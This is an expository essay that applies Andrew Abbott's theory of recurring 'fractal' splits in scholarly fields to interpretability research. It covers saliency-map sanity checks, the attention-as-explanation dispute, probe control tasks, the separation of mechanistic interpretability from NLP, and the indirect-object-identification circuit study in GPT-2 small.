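# Recursive splits within interpretability research

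## Abbott's theory of repeated splits, and the basic terms of interpretability

Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model does and why. Interpretability researchers first split over whether to start from a network's small components or from patterns that run across the whole network. They later split over whether to aim for a complete account of how a network computes or for results that engineers can use now. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that social scientists repeatedly split over the same few oppositions, and that each camp soon repeats the quarrel among its own members. Interpretability researchers may have been doing the same, or they may have changed their approach because tests showed them which methods worked.

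### Inside a neural network

Neural networks, the models that these researchers mostly study, compute in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and hands the new list on. In the plainest kind of layer the step is

h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming list, h′ the outgoing one, and f might, for instance, replace every negative number with zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights (those in b also go by the name of biases). Training consists of adjusting the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. After that they stay the same whatever the input. The lists h and h′ are activations, and they change with every input: a French sentence and an English one pass through identical weights and produce different activations. The unit that computes one entry of such a list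 is a neuron. Current language models have more machinery in each layer than this one line shows, but the difference between fixed weights and changing activations holds for them too.

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers talk about directions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, if a network represents "this text is in French" as a direction, its activations for French text lie further along that direction than its activations for other text.

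A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. To build one for French, they collect activations h from French and non-French sentences, then fit a list of numbers w and a threshold so that w·h (the sum of each entry of w times the matching entry of h) is above the threshold for French. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the network uses it. To find that out, a researcher has to interfere with the computation. One way is to use a steering vector, a direction v that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the network runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding the French direction makes a model answer English questions in French, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

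### A distinction that repeats inside itself

In *Chaos of Disciplines*, Abbott (2000) challenged the belief that the social sciences progress steadily and proposed that they cycle around a stable set of core principles. His essay "After Chaos", whose Spanish version is *Después de Chaos* (Abbott, 2016), summarised and extended this argument. He wrote it because copyright restrictions prevented a translation of the book's first chapter.

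A fractal is a shape that looks the same at every scale. Each frond of a fern, for example, looks like a small fern, and each leaf of the frond looks like a smaller one. Abbott's fractal distinction is the simplest case of this pattern, a two-way opposition that reappears inside each of its sides. His standard example is social research, which divides into quantitative and qualitative research, each of which divides again into a quantitative and a qualitative version.

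| | Quantitative version | Qualitative version |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantitative research** | Regression and other causal linear models | Clustering and scaling |
| **Qualitative research** | Indexing and coding of cultural material | Purely interpretive ethnography |

Clustering sorts cases into groups, and scaling places them along a dimension. Both use numbers, but Abbott counts them as qualitative in the sense that their purpose is to describe. Conversely, scholars who index and code cultural material measure what ethnographers, who live among the people they study, prefer to interpret.

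Abbott says that the four cells are not points on a scale from most to least quantitative, and his examples support him. *Methods of Discovery* (Abbott, 2004), a textbook that grew out of the theory, uses the dispute between positivists, who think that one can and should measure social reality formally, and interpretivists, who deny both. Positivists like surveys, but some survey researchers worry about how respondents understand a question, while others treat differences in understanding as random error. Interpretivists like ethnography, but some ethnographers code their field notes and derive hypotheses from the codes, while others want to know how a person used a particular word in a particular sentence. In some ways, the survey researchers who rely on random error have more in common with the ethnographers who code than with the survey researchers who worry about how questions are understood.

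Something similar happened between whole disciplines. Historians traditionally told stories about particular events, while sociologists looked for general causes. Then some historians took up causal methods, and later some sociologists took up narrative. According to Abbott, these historians ended up closer to quantitative social science than to mainstream history, and these sociologists ended up closer in method to history than to mainstream sociology. If there had been a single scale from narrative to causal analysis, the two groups would have passed each other on it, though each kept its disciplinary name.

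Abbott also separates fractal distinctions from ordinary hierarchies. In most hierarchies, the principle of division changes from one level to the next, as when a library sorts its books by subject and then by author. A fractal distinction uses the same principle at every level, so a field that divides twice has divided fractally only if the second division repeats the first.

It can be hard to tell whether two divisions are the same, because people's positions on different oppositions are often correlated. Abbott lists six oppositions that social scientists of the late twentieth century tended to lump together, including positivism against interpretation, analysis against narrative, and social structure against culture. He pictures each as an axis in a six-dimensional space, and each choice of side as a step of length one along that axis. If everyone who steps to the positivist side also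 steps to the analytic side, and likewise for the other pairs, then after any number of rounds all the researchers stand on one line, and the six distinctions are in effect one. The looser the association, the more of the space the researchers occupy. By the same reasoning, interpretability's disputes over where to start and what to aim at are one opposition only to the extent that a researcher's answer to the first predicts their answer to the second.

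### Labels that depend on the comparison

Linguists call words such as "here" and "I" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. Abbott applies the term to the names of scholarly camps. He compares fractal distinctions to kinship. Two social scientists who meet can argue briefly about positivism and interpretation and work out how far back their common ancestor lies. The method works for any pair, however near or distant, because the same distinction is available at every level. But the label means little outside the comparison. A social scientist who hears a stranger call herself a positivist does not yet know how her work relates to his own. Lybeck's *The University Revolution*, a study of modern higher education that draws on Abbott, quotes him as saying that a fractal distinction "generates endless misunderstandings".

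Abbott's most vivid example is the sociology of science in the 1980s. Other sociologists regarded everyone in that specialty as a constructionist, someone who thinks that people make up social reality as they go along, but the specialists still argued among themselves over realism and constructionism. Some took science as a given type of knowledge and asked how larger social structures shaped it, while others held that nobody could say what science was without following scientists' daily talk. Criminology, which sociologists widely regarded as a realist field, had the same debate. Labelling theorists argued in the 1950s that a criminal was a person who had been arrested, charged, convicted and sentenced, and that many who committed the same acts dropped out at some stage of this process. The remaining realists then disagreed over arrest statistics. Recorded crime in Chicago rose 83 per cent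 in 1962 because reporting procedures had changed, and a vocal group wanted to survey victims instead. Designing those surveys raised constructionist questions again, such as whether a series of harassing acts is one event or many.

Scholars can also use indexical labels in disputes, and Abbott describes two ways of doing so. A scholar can trace her position back to an ancestor she shares with an opponent, then present the opponent's position as a variant of her own. Or she can ignore the shared ancestry and emphasize local differences, so that a closely related position looks foreign. Adloff and Büttner (2013), in *Die Vielfalt soziologischen Erklärens und die (Un-)Vermeidbarkeit des Eklektizismus*, describe a dispute in German sociology over how to classify a single model. Hartmut Esser, long a proponent of rational choice theory, extended it to cover how people interpret situations. He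 and his collaborator Clemens Kroneberg then said that they no longer represented rational choice but an integration of sociology's three main paradigms. Karl-Dieter Opp, a rational choice theorist, replied that the new model was an extension of a broad theory of rational action. Interpretive sociologists also continued to place Esser in the rational choice camp.

### Differentiation and the fractal cycle

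Abbott calls some branching of fields differentiation, as when biology divided into evolution, ecology, genetics, microbiology and other specialties, and genetics in turn produced molecular genetics. Everything that descends from branch A has only A's qualities, and the opposition between A and its neighbour B does not recur among A's descendants. In a fractal split, by contrast, A separates from B and then divides into an A version and a B version of itself.

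In Abbott's cycle, a field splits into A and B, the two sides come into conflict, and B loses. B's reputation suffers, but its subject matter remains, and the members of A now have to deal with it. They take over B's topics and approaches, a step that Abbott calls remapping. Some of them favor these topics and approaches more than others do, so A now contains an A wing and a B wing, and members of both still think of themselves as "really A". If the B wing wins the next round, its members have to absorb A's concerns in turn.

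Abbott's worked example is the defeat of consensus theory in American sociology in the 1970s. Consensus theorists explained social stability by the norms that people share. Conflict theorists, who understood social life as a struggle between groups, found it easy to attack the idea of institutions while it seemed to express an unthinking faith in stability. After they won, they faced economists, who saw the whole social level as an illusion produced by individual behaviour in markets. With the consensus theorists gone, the conflict theorists had to argue that institutions and stability were real, which made them the consensus party in the wider comparison with economics.

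Remapping explains why old ideas come back looking new. Once the winners describe the losers' concerns in their own vocabulary, few people recognise those concerns. Adloff and Büttner quote a sentence from the book, "A generation triumphs over its elders, then calmly resurrects their ideas". For example, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann drew on phenomenological philosophy to write about "symbolic universes", and followers of Michel Foucault drew on literary theory to write about "discourse". Abbott treats the second as a rediscovery of the first, though never an exact one, since the new setting changes the meaning. He also points to the many articles with titles of the form "bringing X back in".

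Abbott calls one turn of this cycle, from the split in an orthodoxy to the redivision of the winners, a generational paradigm. The word "generational" refers to academic careers. A first generation writes interesting, unconventional work. A second consolidates it in systematic treatises and trains the first graduate students. The new paradigm fits its facts closely at first because its founders naturally pick facts that suit it, but these run out. Cautious recruits then apply it mechanically to new material, while bolder ones try it on harder material, relax its assumptions or add variables to its simple equations. The paradigm loses its original clarity, and young scholars who want to advance move into opposition. They have good reason to do so where universities are not growing, because promotion is hard to get and novelty, real or imagined, is highly rewarded.

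Most paradigms, like that of the labelling theorists, drift towards an eclectic middle as they absorb more. But in some cases, including several groups in the sociology of science, the adherents keep splitting at the extreme edge until only small sects remain. Not every paradigm exhausts itself within a generation, and Abbott names academic feminism as one with considerable continuity.

### Where Abbott expects the cycle, and where he does not

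Abbott places two limits on this theory. One is that fractal conflict is more likely when the resources that would otherwise let groups differentiate are scarce. Presumably this is because dissenters in a growing field can found a specialty with its own posts and students instead of competing with their former colleagues. Once the field stops growing, they can advance only if those colleagues lose out.

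The second limit concerns accumulation, which Abbott explains by sorting social knowledge into three levels. The bottom level consists of recorded facts such as births, deaths and financial transactions, which accumulate easily. The middle level consists of generational paradigms, in which knowledge grows for a time and then dissolves. The top level consists of very general starting points, such as the view that social life is only what independent individuals produce by interacting, or the opposite view, which Abbott associates with Émile Durkheim, that society is a reality of its own. Each has supported a long tradition of research, and none can decisively refute the others. In the natural sciences, by contrast, middle-range theories incorporate the facts, and general theories incorporate the middle-range theories. Abbott holds that the social sciences are distinctive because their knowledge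 does not accumulate at the most abstract level.

Abbott qualifies the contrast by saying that the nested structure is central to the ideology of natural science, though not necessarily to most of its practice. He is therefore comparing natural science as its practitioners describe it with social science as he has observed it, which makes the limit less firm than it first appears. His detailed cases, which include research on stress between 1965 and 1985 and the sociology of deviance, come from the social sciences, so they cannot show how far the cycle extends beyond them.

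Scholars fail to agree at the top partly because they want different things from an explanation. Abbott distinguishes three views of what an explanation is. On the pragmatic view, people have explained something when they can intervene in it, as a doctor can once she knows which germ causes a disease. On the semantic view, an explanation is a translation into terms that need no further explanation, and on the syntactic view, it is an argument with the right logical form. Two researchers who want different kinds of explanation can accept all of each other's results and still not agree that anything has been explained. Lybeck adds a reason specific to sociology. He argues that sociologists are free to go on talking among themselves because outsiders so rarely ask them for practical advice. If he is right, researchers in a field whose results somebody needs to use should find it harder to keep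 repeating the same debates.

Disappointing results do not by themselves count against Abbott's theory, because it allows for them. The early stress researchers found only weak correlations between unusual events and unhappiness, so they added "coping" as a step between the two. When the coping variables also proved weak, they began to ask at what point heavy drinking stops being a way of coping and becomes a symptom. Abbott regards that as an interpretive question with no objective answer, although the people asking it were committed positivists. The weak results led them to change course but showed only that they were stuck, and the direction they took came from the old opposition between positivism and interpretation. The rival explanation holds only if researchers compared the alternatives on a common test and chose the one the results favored.

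A determined reader can also find a two-way opposition almost anywhere. Abbott himself asked in the epilogue to his book whether the fractals are really there or whether he imposes them on whatever he studies, and he left the answer for another occasion. The following signs to look for in the history of interpretability are drawn from his mechanism and its conditions. To guard against seeing splits that aren't there, each sign comes with a note on what would count against it.

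1. **The same opposition recurs inside a side.** Members of one camp divide over the question that had separated them from the other camp. A division over a new question is differentiation.
2. **The losers' concerns are taken over.** People who defeated a position start working on its problems or defending its claims, while still describing themselves as its opponents. If the problems simply lapse, there has been no remapping.
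3. **Labels are indexical.** The same researcher or method goes by one name among close colleagues and by the opposite name in wider company, with no change in the work. A label that everyone applies by the same fixed criterion fails this test.
4. **Old ideas return under new names.** The earlier version must have been forgotten or ignored in the meantime. An idea that comes back because somebody removed the obstacle that had stopped it is ordinary progress.
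5. **Resources are scarce.** Posts and funding grow too slowly for dissenters to set up on their own. Rapid growth makes differentiation the likelier outcome.
6. **Cohorts divide by career stage.** Newcomers lead the revolt and established researchers defend the orthodoxy. It tells against the generational account if the people who built an approach are the ones who abandon it.

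## 2016–2021: How mechanistic interpretability separated from earlier explanation research

When Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began to call their work "mechanistic" in 2020, other researchers had been trying to explain neural networks for years, mostly in two separate fields. In computer vision, they mapped the pixels that mattered to a network's decision. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, they trained probes and looked at which words a network attended to. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in both fields showed that these methods could mislead. Mechanistic interpretability was partly a response to those failures in vision, but the case that it was also a response to them in language models, where most of the new field ended up, is much weaker.

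### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. The simplest version uses a gradient. If S(x) is the score that a classifier gives to "bird" for an image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which states, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers invented variants. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM works from the last layer that still keeps the picture's spatial layout, and Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by the one from guided backpropagation.

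Researchers often judged saliency maps by how convincing they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a better test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when no trained weights remained. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test image stayed visible after several steps, although the signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost immediately.

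In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks scored above 95 per cent on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. On a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map can easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

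*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the task. When images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Adebayo and colleagues had shown that a convincing map can be independent of the model, but the 2021 result made their ranking of the methods less secure. Vision researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

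### The dispute over attention

Attention is a component that lets a network weigh some words more heavily than others. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at each word, the component computes

h_α = Σ α_t h_t

where the weights α_t are positive and add up to one. NLP researchers often took a large α_t to mean that word t was responsible for the output.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that reading on recurrent networks, which pass information along a sentence from word to word. If the reading was right, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, and different weights should produce different predictions. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts. In one negative review the network attended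 to "waste", but another set of weights favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) likewise found that erasing the largest attention weight usually did not change the decision.

Part of the reason is the recurrent network. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that such a network mixes information between words before the attention component weighs them, so a weight on position t is not necessarily a weight on word t. Jain and Wallace's own results fit this account, since the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that did not mix information between words.

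Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each review separately and cut them off from the rest of the network, which had learned to compute the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks that made the same predictions with different attention weights, but the new weights were less useful. They tested this by giving each set of weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The alternatives did as well as the originals on only one of four datasets, which concerned patients with anaemia.

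They also found tasks on which attention hardly mattered. When a network that classified news articles was forced to use equal attention weights, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task could show little about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model did. They conceded that, given their own results, anyone seeking a single faithful explanation from attention weights should be cautious. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) was subtitled "Why use attention as explanation when we have saliency methods?" Some language researchers were thus turning to saliency methods while vision researchers were losing confidence in them.

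### Control tasks for probes

Probes had a different problem. A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, in which case its accuracy indicates little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes read ELMo's activations and predicted each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe could do well on this only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined

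selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have memorised most of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The control also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

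Later NLP researchers tried to repair the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations, and it needed less tuning of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with the control task itself. A probe that worked by prompting the language model reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that only the probe, not the model's representations, could explain success on random labels. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to check that its probes picked up more than a step's position in a chain of reasoning.

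### How Olah's group introduced the word

Olah's group had been dissatisfied with saliency maps for some time. In 2018, months before the randomisation test appeared, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* listed them among the field's "impoverished interfaces" because they left too much of the available information unused. Other researchers had already shown that people could manipulate saliency maps, which raised doubts about their reliability, but the group did not give this as its reason.

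*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) contrasted its approach with most interpretability research, which it described as a search for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. It proposed studying individual neurons and weights, as biologists had studied cells once they had microscopes, and spending thousands of hours on this if necessary. The essay opened a series about circuits, the connected components that carry out a computation.

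In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to this series. Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were attracting growing scepticism. After several members of the group moved to the AI company Anthropic, they turned to language models, and in December 2021 they gave the term its first explicit definition. They compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

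### Two communities studying the same models

When the group moved to language models, it entered an existing field. Researchers in NLP had been publishing analyses of neural language models since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on interpretability in 2018. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, added an interpretability track in 2020. By then, NLP researchers had studied attention maps, single neurons, probes and the geometry of activations.

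Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that they were motivated by arguments about existential risk, which a deeper understanding of language models might reduce. They often entered through MATS, a training programme in AI safety, and charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that the newer community existed, and members of that community may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

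The two groups remained apart even after they knew about each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in a 2024 talk that members of the newer community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations from the organisers. They preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

With two communities studying the same models by similar methods, the word "mechanistic" came to have several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four.

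| Sense | What it covers | Work it includes | Work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal accounts of how a network's internal steps turn input into output | Induction heads, which work together to continue a repeated sequence | A probe with no intervention to show that the network uses what the probe finds |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | The same probe | Tests that only compare inputs with outputs |
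| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the newer community | Gradient-based attribution by its members | Causal studies by NLP researchers |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Work from either community | Nothing within interpretability |

Activation patching shows how far the technical and cultural senses of "mechanistic" can diverge. A researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes, so the method is causal and therefore mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, classed it as mechanistic in a 2022 guide and credited it to ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. But he classed ROME itself as not mechanistic, even though it relies on activation patching. Two other teams had already applied the technique to neural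 networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the word "mechanistic" now marks a cultural divide more than a technical one. Their method partly produces this result, because they assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks, not by what the papers do. Still, it is hard to explain on technical grounds how ROME was classified, or why the newer community returned to gradient-based attribution, a relative of the saliency maps that Olah wanted to leave behind.

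The broad cultural sense of "mechanistic" spread partly because NLP researchers adopted the label to show that they were part of the same discussion, and because funders and students were looking for it. An NLP researcher could therefore count as mechanistic to a funder but as an outsider to the newer community, much as the meaning of Abbott's indexical labels depends on the people involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to fix the term's meaning again by reserving it for causal and falsifiable explanations of the model itself. If researchers accepted that criterion, the label's meaning would no longer depend on who was using it.

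### Failed tests or separate circles

In computer vision, the failed tests contributed to the split. Olah chose his term to separate circuits from methods that were losing credibility, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in that field. But the test results did not favour circuits over other replacements. Plain gradients and GradCAM had passed the randomisation test, so a researcher who wanted only a more reliable saliency map could have switched to one of those. Olah and colleagues wanted to know how the network computes its answer, and they judged their evidence by the standards of neuroscience. They did not compare circuits with saliency maps on a common task. The failures made an alternative more attractive, but circuits came from an ambition the group had held before the best-known failure.

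In language research, the tests explain even less of the separation. NLP researchers found the faults in attention and probing themselves, and they responded with better controls and more causal experiments within the same community. Nobody showed that the newcomers' methods succeeded where the existing ones had failed. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued existing NLP work. If so, the main differences were how the newcomers entered the field, where they published and who funded them. Outside funding in particular let them set up on their own without competing for university posts, and Abbott expects ordinary branching under that condition.

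Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the defence of attention, so neither is a neutral observer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes from the other side and gives Olah's ideas more weight. He credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding all the pieces of a network, but acknowledges that his own view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts can be right if the programme was new in its scope and thoroughness but used many existing tools. The evidence that the separation was mainly social is stronger for language models, because largely different groups of people used many of the same methods.

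### The complaint about repeated mistakes

From 2023, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newer community was ignoring their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that a paper on controlling language models through their representations did not engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often covered language models only from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would have missed the attention dispute and control tasks.

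The complaint was about errors as well as credit. The logit lens, a tool popularised by the newer community, converts a model's intermediate activations into words as though they were its final output. Critics found that it did not fully explain what caused the output, an old criticism of probes. Madsen and colleagues describe a longer history of such errors. They divide earlier research into models designed to be explainable, in which they include models with attention, and explanations computed after training, such as saliency maps. In their view, both camps assumed that their explanations were faithful, and any new approach could do the same.

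Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier NLP studies, which had described attention heads one at a time, because it explained how pairs of heads work together. They also observe that the newer community more often backs its interpretations of attention with causal experiments, which the 2019 dispute had shown to be necessary.

Another reply comes from an essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which argues that a young field does not yet know which summary statistics to trust, and that familiar-looking numbers can hide the structure researchers want to study. Later problems with the randomisation test and control tasks give this some support, since both produced clear scores that turned out to depend on hidden assumptions. But the argument defends qualitative research, not neglect of the earlier literature. Nanda conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel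 in 2023 that the newer community had not engaged with the specialised NLP venues. ACL's restrictive preprint rules, since relaxed, had been one deterrent.

Mechanistic interpretability has since adopted some of the older lessons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a baseline for probes and warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity.

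## 2020–2022: Reverse-engineering networks from their components

Between 2020 and 2022, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly tried to explain networks from the bottom up, starting with small parts such as neurons, attention heads and weights. They described several circuits in detail, first in image classifiers and then in language models. They also developed stricter tests for such descriptions, and some of their own best-known results did badly on these tests.

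### The claims of the circuits programme

Olah and colleagues based the programme on three claims, which they labelled speculative. They held that features are the basic units of a neural network and correspond to directions in its activations, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they called universality.

Olah and colleagues' clearest example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some neurons in one of its early layers respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers generated images that made such a neuron respond as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated an image that activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead.

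They then examined how the network builds these detectors. Earlier layers contain cruder curve detectors, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each crude detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. If the two share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The full detector therefore adds up evidence, point by point, that a line runs in the right direction. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce the response. To check this account, the researchers set all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. Many smaller weights remained unexplained.

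There was less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought circuits research could continue without universality, though researchers might then have to study a few important models and hope these did not change every year.

Olah and colleagues preferred to judge interpretability work by the standard of natural science, which requires a claim about a circuit to be falsifiable. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Some other researchers wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and others wanted studies with human users.

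### Activation patching

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most of these models are transformers, whose layers each contain several attention heads, which move information from some tokens to others. Blocks of ordinary neurons, known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), sit between the attention layers.

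Activation patching measures how much one of these components contributes to a behaviour. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input and save its activations. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted input that changes the detail under study. If Mary gives the drink instead, the model should predict "John", and the score should fall.
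3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the score returns towards its clean value.

The share of the behaviour that the component restores is

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the score is 3 on the clean input, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the component restores (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, or 75 per cent, of the lost score. The shares of different components need not add up to 100 per cent, because components can duplicate or counteract one another.

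Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for a task, patching one clean head into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing.

### The indirect-object study

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how a whole language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives something. They studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000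 sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A model can do the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 heads in seven classes carry out most of this procedure.

| Class of head | Role in the task |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
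| Duplicate token heads | Signal that a name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Replace the name movers when a researcher removes them |

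The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They devised path patching, which changes only what one head passes directly to another component, not what travels through other heads. The three heads that raised the logit difference most were in the last layers and attended strongly to the indirect object. To check that these heads copied names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team then looked for the heads that controlled where the name movers attended, and repeated the search one stage further back.

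They found that the earlier heads mainly pass on a position rather than a name. Altering the position in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads caused at least 88 per cent of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the name caused less than 8 per cent.

### Faithfulness, completeness and what remained unexplained

To test whether they had found the right heads, Wang and colleagues compared the average logit difference of the full model, F(M), with that of the circuit alone, F(C). They calculated F(C) by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. According to their companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they had first averaged over the IOI sentences themselves. Those averages still encoded that some name had appeared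 twice, so removing the heads that detect repetition seemed to make little difference.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56. But a faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who found only one of them would have a faithful explanation that missed half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires

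|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where "\ K" means "with K removed". In the example with two identical circuits, removing the known one leaves the explanation with nothing while the model carries on.

There were too many possible sets K to test them all. The gap was small when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, when they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was at least as faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, and did about as badly in the hardest completeness test. The full circuit did better only in the tests that removed random sets or whole classes.

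In 2022, Wang and colleagues also tested whether understanding the circuit had a practical use. Since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The team conceded that, with enough effort, people could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

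Much remained unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attended where they did. The team had not studied what the MLPs contributed, although the model failed at the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names at all.

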